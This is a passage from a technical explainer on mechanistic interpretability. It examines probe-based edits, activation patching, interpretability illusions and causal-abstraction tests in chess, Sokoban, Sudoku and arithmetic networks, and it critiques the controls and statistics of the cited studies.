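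Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar length at the same squares. The table gives success rates, with the standard deviation over five sets of random vectors.

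| Layer | Longer path for the agent: probe vectors | Random vectors | Longer route for a box: probe vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The highest success rate in this table, 98.8%, isn't the best evidence, because at least one set of meaningless vectors also rerouted the agent in more than two thirds of the levels. The five sets of meaningless vectors had a mean success rate of 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, which is possible only if at least one set scored about 69% or higher. These vectors probably worked because the levels offer only two routes, and anything that makes the squares on the short one look unusual may drive the agent to the other.

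Random vectors almost never rerouted a box at layer 3, so the 80.6% there is much more convincing. Writing in a different value thus needs a control as much as deletion does, particularly if the network has few alternatives to choose from. (Each experiment used 200 levels, but these were 25 designs in eight rotated or reflected versions, so the number of independent tests is closer to 25.)

### What 88% and 41% mean in chess

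In the preprint *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) edited a 12-layer transformer that writes chess moves as a starting square followed by a destination. They identified the piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe vector for that piece on its square, as if removing the piece from the board. They then added up the probability the model gave to continuations that would be legal without the piece.

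The paper's abstract reports a success rate of 88% for linear probes and 41% for probes built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These figures are average probabilities, not counts of successful edits. Without any edit, the average is already 41.0%, because the model always spreads some probability over other pieces. The SAE edits therefore had almost no effect, while the linear edits achieved about 81% of the possible improvement, (88.8 − 41.0) / (100 − 41.0).

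Davis and colleagues also added random vectors of the same length. The model's first choice stayed the same in 98.75% of cases with the random vectors and in 0.05% with the probe vectors. General damage therefore can't explain the result, but a direction that merely lowers the score of one square can. The unedited model gives about 59% of its probability to the piece that the edit removes and 0.3% to illegal moves. Deleting that piece's square from the output and rescaling the rest would raise the probability of legal moves from 41% to about 99%, higher than the edit's 88.8%.

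A single example in the same paper is better evidence. In a game that began with White's pawn on e4 and Black's on d5, the model gave a 75.8% probability to moving the e4 pawn, which could capture. Davis and colleagues edited only the black pawns, moving one back to d7 and another forward to e5, which left White's e4 pawn with no legal move. The model then gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the pawn on d2. The edit changed no white piece, so the model seems to have computed the change in White's move from the new position.

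The poor result for SAEs may not generalise. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) found that SAEs seemed better suited than linear probes to isolating what a maze-solving network represents. In chess, probes on SAE features identified the board state with at most 88% accuracy, compared with 95% for probes on the activations, so these particular SAEs had lost some of the information.

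Edits also work best at different layers from those where probes are most accurate. The chess probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8, but edits worked best between layers 3 and 7 and did very little before layer 2. Baldwin found a similar mismatch in about 28,000 tests that overwrote the entire activation with one calculated from another Othello board. Those edits worked best after layers 4 and 5, although the probes peaked at layer 6. Davis and colleagues suggest that early edits come before the network has computed the relevant fact, and late edits come after the network has used it.

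### The Sudoku transplant

Kniazev and Fijalkow ran their experiment on 300 states in which the transformer was about to write a placement. Take the puzzle from the first section, where the model might be about to put a 4 in row 9, column 4. Neither the row, the column nor the bottom middle box contains a 4 yet. One position later in the sequence, after the model has written the placement, all three do. Kniazev and Fijalkow took the later activation's components along the three matching probe directions and wrote them into the earlier activation. With x_t as the earlier activation, x_(t+1) as the later one and each w_S scaled to length 1, this is

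x_t′ = x_t + Σ [w_S·(x_(t+1) − x_t)] w_S

where S runs over row 9, column 4 and the bottom middle box. (The sum replaces the three components exactly if the directions are at right angles to one another.) If the model uses these facts, the placement it was about to write should now look illegal, and its logit should fall. Before the patch, that logit averaged 16.8.

| Label in the patching results | Probable layer | Fall in the target's logit | Top prediction changed | New top prediction valid |
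|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 14.0 | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| L1 | 2 | 8.7 | 95.3% | 69.0% |
| L2 | 3 | 15.1 | 99.3% | 72.3% |
| L3 | 4 | 23.7 | 99.3% | 76.3% |
| L4 | 5 | 24.8 | 99.7% | 72.7% |
| L5 | 6 | 22.1 | 99.7% | 65.0% |
| L6 | 7 | 21.8 | 99.7% | 59.7% |
| L7 | 8 | 19.2 | 99.3% | 60.7% |

The second column is an inference, because Kniazev and Fijalkow number the layers from 1 to 8 in their probing results but from L0 to L7 in their intervention results. The model has eight layers, so L0 is most likely the activation after the first layer, and L4 the activation after the fifth. The effects jump at L3, which fits this reading because L3 would then be layer 4, where the substructure probes become exact. If L0 instead meant the activation before the first layer, it would contain nothing about the board except the latest token, and the large effect there would be even harder to attribute to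 a representation of the board.

At L4, the target's logit fell from 16.8 to −7.9, and the top prediction changed in 299 of the 300 states. This large effect mostly shows that the patch stops the model from writing one particular placement, which is a much less specific result than the change in White's move in chess.

The share of valid new predictions needs a baseline before it can show that the model still behaves sensibly after a patch. A Sudoku often has several correct placements available. If a patch only lowered the target's logit, the model's second choice would become its prediction, and that would often be valid too. Researchers can measure how often by removing the target from the unpatched model's output and checking whether the runner-up is valid. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report this figure. If it were about 75%, the validity scores would add no evidence beyond the fall in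 the logit.

A lower validity score wouldn't necessarily count against the patch either. The three directions encode that a 4 is in the row, column and box, but not that the cell itself is filled. In the worked example, this removes the cell's only candidate, leaving an empty cell that no digit fits. An early example from the same project suggests how the model responds to such a contradiction. A cell in row 2 could hold only an 8, and pushing the activation away from "8 is still possible in row 2" made the model predict other digits for that cell. Those predictions would be invalid on the original board.

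The rules allow a more specific test. A 4 in row 9 leaves 7 as the only candidate in row 9, column 6, so the patched model should raise the logit for placing a 7 there, even though the patch doesn't involve the digit 7. If this logit rose, and similar ones rose in other puzzles, later layers would almost certainly be using the patched facts to work out candidates.

### Other ways to lower the target's logit

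Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that their causal evidence for these directions comes from a single patching protocol. Their published numbers are consistent with several other explanations of the fall in the logit. None of these is established, but a small experiment could test each one.

They report no control directions for this patch, so general damage could still explain the effect. A size-matched control would move each activation as far as the real patch does, but along three random directions. In chess, random vectors of matching length rarely changed the model's choice, and they would probably do little in Sudoku as well. A more informative control would again use the same kind of fact elsewhere on the board, moving the activation equally far along the directions for a 4 in another row, column and box. This should lower the logits for placing a 4 there and leave those at the target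 mostly unchanged.

The choice of donor is a bigger problem. At the next position, the latest token is the target placement. A model that has learned not to write the same placement twice may lower that placement's score there, regardless of what it represents about rows and columns. If the probe directions also partly encode the latest token's identity, the patch copies the information that the placement was just written along with the three constraints.

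A better donor would be a board where the three facts are true but the placement never happened. The worked puzzle is such a board for the digit 1, because the row, column and box all rule it out of the empty cell in row 9, column 4. Researchers could copy these three components into a different puzzle where the model is about to put a 1 in that cell. If the constraints cause the effect, the logit should fall about as far as in the original experiment. If it falls much less, most of the published effect came from the latest token.

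The results for the early layers make this explanation more likely. Patching after the first layer already lowers the target's logit by 14.0 and changes 98.7% of top predictions, but the substructure representation forms only at layer 4. In chess, edits after the first layer had hardly any effect. An early patch could still work through the constraints if later layers build their representation partly from the patched components. To test this, researchers could patch after the first layer and read all 243 substructure variables at layer 5. If the patch works through the constraints, the three relevant variables should change to "yes" and the other 240 should stay the same.

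The extra effect at layer 4 is more persuasive than the total effect. The drop in the logit grows by 8.7 points between L2 and L3, which is where the representation forms. We can't attribute all of this increase to the constraints, because the patch may also move the activation farther in later layers, and Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report the distances. Repeating the patch with equal distances at every layer would settle whether distance explains part of the increase.

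The model's output layer provides another possible shortcut. It has one vector for each of the 729 placements, and a placement's logit depends on how closely the final activation matches its vector. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that the similarities between these vectors reflect the rules. The vectors for two placements of the same digit in the same row have a cosine of about 0.2, which rises to about 0.37 if the placements also share a box, while those for unrelated placements are nearly orthogonal. The output vectors for placing a 4 in row 9 therefore share a component. If the probe direction for "4 stands in row 9" points away from that component, adding it lowers all those logits directly, because the residual stream carries the added vector to the output without any later layer having to use it.

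Researchers could separate this direct effect from the total by holding the later layers at their normal outputs, as in the measurement of self-repair. Even a purely direct effect could reflect real use of the representation, since lowering the logit for every 4 in row 9 is a good way to obey the row rule. But the direct route has no obvious way to raise the logit for a 7 in row 9, column 6, which the rules also require.

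Of these alternatives, the latest token seems the most likely source of the 14 logits after the first layer, and the output vectors may well account for part of the effect in later layers. The transformer still probably uses the substructure directions somewhere, because the patch's effect is so large and grows where the representation forms. But the patch doesn't yet show that later layers use "a 4 stands in row 9" as a constraint on the other cells.

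### A patch that works through a dormant route

A patch can also change the output through a route that the network does not normally use. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when some fact is true and −1 when it is false, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, and the output equals this second number. The output therefore never depends on the fact at this location. Take a base input where the fact is false, with activation (−1, 0), and a donor input where it is true, with activation (1, 0).

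| What the researcher copies from the donor | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| the first number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| the second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| the component along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| the component along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| the whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |

The donor and the base differ by √2 along the first diagonal direction, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). This changes the output from 0 to 1, as if the network used the fact. The direction combines what Makelov and colleagues call a disconnected part, which varies with the fact but affects nothing, and a dormant part, which affects the output but normally stays constant. They call the apparent success an interpretability illusion.

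They found a real case in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. It found an effective direction in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had judged unimportant for the task. On a measure of how far the model's preference between the two names moved, patching that direction scored 46.7%, while patching the entire layer scored −8%, according to Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*

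Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply, arguing that explanations most people would accept can also meet this definition of an illusion. The two groups partly disagree about how to describe the same numbers. The table could equally describe a network with two real routes, along the two diagonals, whose effects of 1 and −1 always cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is equivalent but find it implausible, because their results suggest that such a pair would have to exist in nearly every feed-forward layer between two parts of the network that communicate a fact. Under either description, a natural change in the fact does not affect the output through this location, so the successful patch is not evidence that the network normally acts on the fact there.

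Copying the whole activation exposes the problem, and Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every patch with it. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patches along perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole activation, as 1 and −1 add up to 0 in the table. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the remaining directions shift the output the opposite way. Training often selects such directions. In one language model reading film reviews, patching along a trained direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, instead of to make the effect as large as possible, most of the excess disappeared.

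The Sudoku patch is less susceptible to this illusion than these examples. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained their directions to read the board, and the training did not reward a large effect on the output. They also patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions than inside a feed-forward layer. But a probe direction can include a dormant part by accident, and Kniazev and Fijalkow did not report a whole-activation patch for comparison.

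If L7 means the activation after the last layer, that comparison requires no new experiment there. Only the output layer follows, so copying the entire next activation would reproduce the model's next output. Researchers can therefore read the reference value from an ordinary run, as the logit the model gives to a placement it has just written. The three-direction patch left the target's logit at −2.4 on average. If the ordinary logit were well above that, say 5, the patch would have lowered the target's logit more than the model does, and the other directions would normally have raised it partway back.

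Nobody has published the corresponding experiment on HRM. Researchers could write "this digit breaks the column rule" into the representation of a cell whose digit is correct, then check whether HRM changes the digit more often than after an equally large random change to the representation. They could also write "no violation" into a clashing cell, which should make HRM more likely to keep the digit. As after a deletion, HRM could recompute the true value at the next update. But a single wrong revision right after the patch would be visible in the draft, even if HRM later corrected it and its final accuracy stayed the same.

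## From a used variable to the algorithm the network runs

Even a flawless transplant experiment would not show how the Sudoku transformer uses a fact like "7 is in column 4". To claim that the network runs the textbook algorithm, researchers have to find the parts that write this variable and the parts that read it, and show that the whole network responds to changes as the algorithm would.

Kniazev and Fijalkow propose such an account for naked singles, which are cells with exactly one candidate. Attention heads in the middle layers each collect the digits from particular rows, columns or boxes and lower those digits' scores. After the last attention part, the correct digit has the highest score in its cell. Neurons in the last feed-forward network then respond to naked singles and raise the scores of all placements in those cells.

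### Attention heads that apply one rule

The transformer has 64 attention heads, eight in each layer. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured how strongly each head attends from the end-of-clues marker to each clue, averaged over 6,400 puzzles. Many heads in the middle layers concentrate on one box, or on a group of three neighbouring rows, columns or boxes. The researchers also calculated how much each head adds directly to each placement's logit, by multiplying the head's output by the output layer's vector for that placement. A head that attends to three neighbouring columns lowers a digit's logits throughout any of those columns that already contain the digit and raises them in the others.

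This calculation leaves out whatever later layers do with the head's output, so they also ablated three of the heads. They replaced each head's output at the marker with its average over 1,280 other puzzles and measured the logits of illegal placements, which would repeat a digit. As a control, they used another substructure of the same type, one the head doesn't specialise in.

| Head | Region it attends to | Change in illegal logits there | Change in the control |
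|---|---|---|---|
| in layer 4 | columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| in layer 5 | rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| in layer 6 | the central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

General damage can't easily explain this result, because it should have affected both regions. The control is the kind that the transplant experiment lacks.

The effect is modest, though. Raising an illegal placement's logit by 1.43 makes it about four times as likely relative to placements whose logits stay the same, which matters little if the model gave it almost no chance before. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report whether the model made more mistakes. The heads evidently help suppress illegal digits, but the model may not need any one of them to follow the rule.

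They also don't report what happened to legal placements in the same region. If the logits for those placements rose just as much, the layer 4 head would be suppressing every placement in columns 4 to 6. The direct contributions are evidence against this, since they differ between present and missing digits, but it would be easy to check in the ablated runs.

### Neurons that fill one cell

Kniazev and Fijalkow searched the 3,456 neurons in the last feed-forward network for those whose average activation was at least 3 higher when a particular cell had exactly one candidate than when it had any other number. They found 91. Each of the board's 81 cells has one such neuron, except for ten cells that have two.

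These neurons in effect select the cell to fill next. An active neuron raises the logits of all nine digits in its cell by almost the same amount and leaves other cells nearly unchanged. The neurons don't choose the digit. In more than a million naked singles, the correct digit already had the highest logit within its cell 98.77% of the time before the activation reached these neurons.

The ablation used 1,000 boards with two naked singles. It substituted average activations for those of the neurons representing the cell that the model was about to fill. The logit of that placement fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the other naked single rose by 0.66. The gap between them therefore shifted by about 12 logits, reducing the odds of the first placement relative to the second by a factor of about 170,000. Because both placements come from the same board and run, the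 comparison controls for almost everything except the ablated neurons.

(The output weights alone give a boost of only 3.00 logits per neuron. That is probably the boost per unit of activation, and an active neuron would then be about 3.8 units above its average. The small rise in the other placement may come from the final normalisation, as some self-repair does.)

The ablation is strong evidence that the model needs these neurons to fill in a naked single, but weaker evidence about what activates them. A neuron might respond to one digit having a large lead over the others in its cell, which on most boards coincides with the cell having only one candidate. Hidden singles would distinguish these two explanations, because the rules force the digit even though the cell still has several candidates. A neuron that detects single candidates should be inactive in those cells, while one that responds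 to a large lead may still be active.

### The links between the parts

The account still has two gaps, one upstream of the constraint variables and one downstream. The head ablations measure logits, not the variables, so they don't show that the heads write "7 stands in column 4". To test this, researchers could ablate the layer 4 head and then run the substructure probes. If the head writes the variables for columns 4 to 6, the probes for those columns should fail and the probes for other columns should still work.

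No one has shown that the naked-single neurons depend on the variables, either. Researchers could test this on the worked puzzle by changing "7 stands in column 4" to "no" in a middle layer. The cell in row 9 would then no longer be a naked single, so its neuron should stop activating. The neuron for the cell in row 5, which can't take a 7 either way, should behave as before.

The account also covers only naked singles. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't explain how the model finds hidden singles or how it guesses and backtracks, and they acknowledge that they haven't fully explained how the heads select what to attend to. The phrase "an end-to-end algorithmic account" is therefore too strong, although these component tests are the best causal evidence in their paper.

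### Blocking the comparison between cells

Nobody has published a comparable list of parts for HRM. But researchers can block the communication between cells that any comparison of digits requires, which an erasure of stored violations leaves intact. Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026), in *One Model, Two Roles*, did this in a relative of HRM called Asymmetric Input Recurrence (AIR). AIR uses one four-layer transformer f for both updates and adds the puzzle x̃ only in the low-level one:

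z_L ← f(z_L + z_H + x̃)

z_H ← f(z_H + z_L)

They trained five networks and ran each on the same 1,000 Sudokus while changing attention in one type of update. They left the last high-level update of each cycle unchanged because the output layer uses its result. A cell's neighbours are the 20 other cells in its row, column and box.

| What cells can attend to | Correct cells, low-level updates changed | Solved | Correct cells, high-level updates changed | Solved |
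|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything, as usual | 83.6% | 55.2% | 83.6% | 55.2% |
| everything, with equal weight | 51.2% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 36.9% |
| everything but neighbours | 53.7% | 0.0% | 59.8% | 0.8% |
| only neighbours | 64.2% | 12.8% | 81.7% | 51.2% |
| 20 random cells | 51.1% | 0.0% | not reported | not reported |

The network solves almost no puzzles when a cell is cut off from its 20 neighbours, but cutting it off from the 60 other cells lowers the share of solved puzzles by only 4 percentage points. The network therefore depends on communication between cells that the rules link, not simply on seeing many cells.

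Shen and colleagues stress a different comparison. With low-level attention restricted to 20 cells, the networks got 64.2% of cells right when these were the true neighbours and 51.1% when they were chosen at random (p = 0.053). The choice of cells could still matter, because the 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about −0.2 to +26 points. The random sets also contained about five true neighbours on average (20 × 20/80), which reduces the contrast. The test treated the two groups as independent, but the same five networks ran in both conditions, so comparing each network with itself would probably have given a more precise estimate. In mazes, the corresponding difference was clear (93.8% against 84.6%, p < 0.0001).

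Shen and colleagues also counted the cells that clash with another cell, including correct cells that clash with wrong ones, and divided that count by the number of wrong cells. When they made the low-level updates attend equally to everything, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 1.41. The networks' mistakes had been fairly consistent with one another, but after the change many more of them broke rules. Shen and colleagues conclude that low-level attention helps keep the grid consistent.

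The control for this conclusion is too mild. Equal attention in the high-level updates left the ratio at 0.91, but it also left 78.5% of cells correct, so it damaged the network far less than the intervention it is compared with. Blocking the neighbours in the high-level updates would have been a closer match, with 59.8% of cells correct, but the paper gives no violation count for it. The ratio of 0.91 also varied widely between networks (standard deviation 0.38), so a rise of up to about half a violation per wrong cell remains possible.

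These experiments show which cells have to exchange information, but not what that information is. A neighbour could pass on its digit, its candidates or a record of a violation. AIR may also differ from HRM, since freezing either of AIR's states reduces the share of solved puzzles to zero, whereas freezing z_L hardly changes HRM's accuracy.

### When derivatives follow the rules and patches don't

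In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) found conflicting evidence about whether influence in HRM itself travels along rows and columns. They sorted every pair of Sudoku cells by which rule, if any, connects them. Of the 80 other cells, 8 share a given cell's box, 6 share only its row, 6 share only its column and 60 share none of these. If influence did not depend on the rules, these groups would receive 10%, 7.5%, 7.5% and 75% of it.

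They measured influence in three ways. First, they computed the derivative, which measures how strongly a tiny change in one cell's vector affects another's. Second, they used patching, adding random noise to one cell and recording the effect on the others. Third, they deleted the 30 most important features of a sparse autoencoder, one at a time, and recorded the changes in the logits.

In the derivatives for HRM's low-level state, pairs in the same column account for about 25% of the influence, more than three times the chance level. Patching and feature deletion gave results close to chance for every group. Miyanishi and Morimura infer that the preference for constraint lines belongs to the representation as a whole, not to single features or patches.

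The size of the noise may explain part of the conflict. If K is the matrix of derivatives from one cell to another and ε is noise with standard deviation σ in every entry, then for small noise

E‖Kε‖² = σ²‖K‖²

where ‖K‖² is the sum of the squared derivatives. Small random patches would therefore have to show the same pattern as the derivatives if both measured the same change in the vectors. The patches were not small, since the researchers scaled the noise to lower accuracy at the patched cell by roughly 30%. Differences in what they measured afterwards could also contribute.

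The derivatives are not clear evidence that the network applies the Sudoku rules either. The rules treat rows and columns alike, so a network that applied them evenly should show the same preference for both. Tiny changes and random noise also don't resemble the changes in a real draft, where a cell might go from 7 to 3. A better test would replace one cell's vector with its vector from a draft in which that cell holds a different digit, and record which cells respond.

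In the paper's main text, 37.4% of the effect of patching the high-level state stays within the 3×3 box, against a baseline of 11.1%, which appears to contradict the near-chance patching result. But the baseline is 9 cells out of 81, so the measure seems to include the patched cell itself. If that cell accounted for 30% of the effect and the rest were spread by chance over the other cells, the total would also be about 37%.

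### Causal abstraction on a small example

Researchers can test whether a network runs a whole algorithm by making the same change in both and comparing the effects. The network matches the algorithm if each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to some part of the network's activation, such that changing that part always has the effect that changing the variable would have. Researchers call this relation causal abstraction.

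Suppose the task is to decide whether a 7 may go in a certain empty cell. One algorithm uses two yes-or-no variables:

P = 1 if a 7 stands in the cell's row or column

B = 1 if a 7 stands in its box

It rules out 7 if P or B is 1. Now take a network whose activation consists of two numbers,

x = (P + B, P − B)

and which rules out 7 whenever the first number is above 0.5. The network always gives the right answer, but neither number is P.

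An interchange intervention runs the network on two boards, a base and a source, and copies the part that supposedly holds P from the source into the base. The algorithm predicts the result by taking P from the source and B from the base. Let the base have a 7 in the column but not in the box, and the source a 7 in the box only:

| | P | B | Activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | 7 ruled out |
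| Source | 0 | 1 | (1, −1) | 7 ruled out |
| Algorithm's prediction after the swap | 0 | 0 | | 7 allowed |

This pair is a demanding test because neither board alone gives the predicted answer. If researchers copy the first number from the source into the base, the activation stays at (1, 1) and the network still rules out 7, contrary to the prediction. If they instead copy the component along (1, 1)/√2, which is √2 in the base and 0 in the source, the activation becomes (0, 0) and the network allows 7, as predicted.

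Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs for which the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction. P and B can take four combinations of values on each board, so there are 16 pairs. In four of them, the swap should change the network's answer on the base board.

| Direction copied | Correct out of 16 | Correct out of the 4 that should change |
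|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 12 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 12 | 0 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 16 | 4 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | 10 | 1 |

Copying the second number never changes the answer, but it still scores 75% on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) because most swaps shouldn't change the answer. IIA therefore needs a base rate, just as probe accuracy does, and researchers should report results separately for the pairs where the answer should change.

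When nobody knows the right direction, researchers can train one with distributed alignment search, the method behind the GPT-2 example in the previous section. The search starts with an arbitrary direction and adjusts it over many swaps so that the network gives the predicted answer more often. In the example, the direction would turn from (1, 0) towards (1, 1)/√2. Researchers then calculate IIA on new pairs. For a variable with more than one dimension, the search rotates a set of directions together.

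The method can distinguish two algorithms that give identical answers. Suppose a rival algorithm first computes Q, which is 1 if the column or the box contains a 7, and then rules out 7 if Q is 1 or the row contains a 7. A base with a 7 only in its row and a base with a 7 only in its column both produce the activation (1, 1). Under the rival algorithm, setting Q to 0 leaves 7 ruled out in the first case but allows it in the second. The network can't respond differently to identical activations, so the rival algorithm fails no matter where in this activation researchers look for Q.

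### A specification tested in advance

In 2026, Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, applied this test to transformers that add 1 to a binary number. They took a program from formal language theory and converted it into a causal model before examining the networks. For each output position k, the program computes three variables:

- the input bit b_k
- the carry, which is 1 if all bits to the right of k are 1
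- the output bit, which is 1 if exactly one of the other two is 1

For example, adding 1 to 1011 gives 1100. The second output bit from the left is 1 because the input bit there is 0 and the carry is 1. Adding 1 to 1110 gives 1111, where the second output bit is also 1, but because the input bit is 1 and the carry is 0. Copying only the carry from 1110 into 1011 should therefore change the second output bit to 0, even though it is normally 1 for both numbers.

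The program also implies where each variable should appear in a two-layer transformer. An attention part has to fetch the input bit, and the feed-forward parts have to compute the rest. Lu and colleagues trained five networks on 16-bit numbers and searched for one direction per variable in each of four places:

| Place in the network | Input bit | Carry | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| first attention part | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
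| first feed-forward part | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| second attention part | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| second feed-forward part | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Each variable scores highest where the program implies it should. In networks with random weights, all three scores were about 0.50. These results are more convincing than an algorithm someone proposes after looking at a network, because the predictions could easily have failed.

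Swaps along probe directions did much worse in the same networks, reaching an IIA of only 0.68 to 0.82, even though the probes decoded all three variables with at least 97% accuracy. The best direction for reading a variable usually isn't the best one for changing it (see the section on erasure). If the same holds in the Sudoku transformer, an alignment search might find directions with more specific effects than the substructure probes' directions.

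As another control, Lu and colleagues tested a wrong program, in which the output bit is 1 if the input bit, the carry, or both are 1. Its IIA for the output bit was only 0.54, which is puzzling because the right and wrong programs differ only when both variables are 1. For random 16-bit numbers, that happens in about one output bit out of 16. With the uniform sampling the paper describes, a direction that scores 0.97 for the right program should also score above 0.9 for the wrong one. The test pairs may have contained unusually many carries. Until someone explains the low score, the untrained networks are the more reliable control.

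### Readable values that the output doesn't receive

An alignment search can also fail to find the variables that probes suggest, and an arithmetic model shows how this happens. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. D says which digit, counting from 0 at the right:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 300, B = 16 and D = 1, the steps are to compute 16¹ = 16, divide 300 by 16 to get 18.75, round down to 18, and take 18 mod 16 = 2. Across three networks, 99.83% of answers to new questions were correct.

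Linear probes at the D token, which comes after N and B in the prompt, predicted B^D almost perfectly and N/B^D with an R² of 0.96 (1 is perfect). A regression on N, B and D themselves reached an R² of only 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for N/B^D. These results alone would suggest that the transformer calculates the power and the quotient at that token and sends the quotient on to the answer.

Some of these values were already readable before training, sometimes nearly as well as afterwards. So Darade and Thorat tested what the answer positions receive from the D token. They replaced all the vectors that the answer positions could read from that token through attention, using the corresponding vectors from a second prompt, and left the rest of the run unchanged. If the answer positions received the quotient, changing any of the three inputs in the second prompt should affect the answer.

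| What differs in the second prompt | Original answer kept | Answer of the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| only N | 100% | 0% |
| only B | 100% | 0% |
| only D | 0% | 99.84% |

The answer positions therefore receive D from this token, but no information about N or B that affects the answer. The quotient can be read from this token but doesn't reach the answer positions by this route. A search for the most important connections gave a similar result. The networks still answered 93.4% of questions correctly with about 28% of the possible connections between positions, and N, B and D reached the answer positions along mostly separate paths.

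Darade and Thorat's result rules out only one location for the staged algorithm. They leave open the possibility that the transformer computes the quotient at the answer positions, where they haven't worked out the calculations.

Researchers could run the same experiment on the Sudoku transformer. The substructure variables are readable at the end-of-clues marker, but the network produces only the first placement directly from that position. Later positions can attend to the clues instead. Researchers could replace the vectors that later positions read from the marker with vectors from another board. If the later placements didn't change, the variables stored at the marker would matter only for the first placement, and the network would have to work out the constraints again at each later position.

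### When too many algorithms fit

An alignment search has to restrict how it translates between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm. To see why in a simplified case, suppose every input produces a different activation. The translation can then identify the base and the source from their activations, compute the algorithm's prediction, and substitute the activation of an input for which the network gives that answer. This scores 100% on every pair, but the translation, rather than the network, is computing the algorithm's prediction. The paper also reports perfect scores for language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

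Restricting the search to linear directions removes most of this freedom. The scores of about 0.50 for Lu and colleagues' untrained networks suggest that a single direction wasn't flexible enough to fit their program by itself. But the restriction can also make a correct algorithm fail the test. If HRM marked violations with a different direction for each digit, no single direction would represent the variable. Researchers would then need a more flexible translation and evidence, for instance from untrained networks, that it can't fit the algorithm by itself. Even a single trained direction can exploit a dormant route, as in GPT-2.

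Several algorithms can also pass the same tests when the translation is simple. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with very small networks that compute logical functions. More than one algorithm matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in several places. They suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it.

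Lu and colleagues' results support the claim that the binary networks use a carry, but they don't determine how the networks compute it. A different program could first find the position of the rightmost 0, then set the carry to 1 at that position and everywhere to its right. It would produce exactly the same carries, so it would pass every test of the input bit, the carry and the output bit. To decide between the programs, researchers would have to look for a separate variable that encodes the position of the rightmost 0.

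Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) set out to compare two algorithms a network might use in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute the remainder when a² − b² is divided by 113. The network could square both numbers and subtract, or multiply a + b by a − b. Probes recovered the two squares almost perfectly but hardly recovered the sum and difference at all, and an alignment search also favoured the squares.

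In a second experiment by Lepori and colleagues, the network had to ignore one of its inputs, but nonlinear probes could still read a value calculated from that input. Linear probes and the causal tests did not detect it. The researchers also point out that causal abstraction requires a complete hypothesis about how all the variables interact, which nobody has for most tasks. Sudoku's rules provide such a hypothesis for naked singles, but not for the patterns a network may have learned from 2.7 million solved puzzles.
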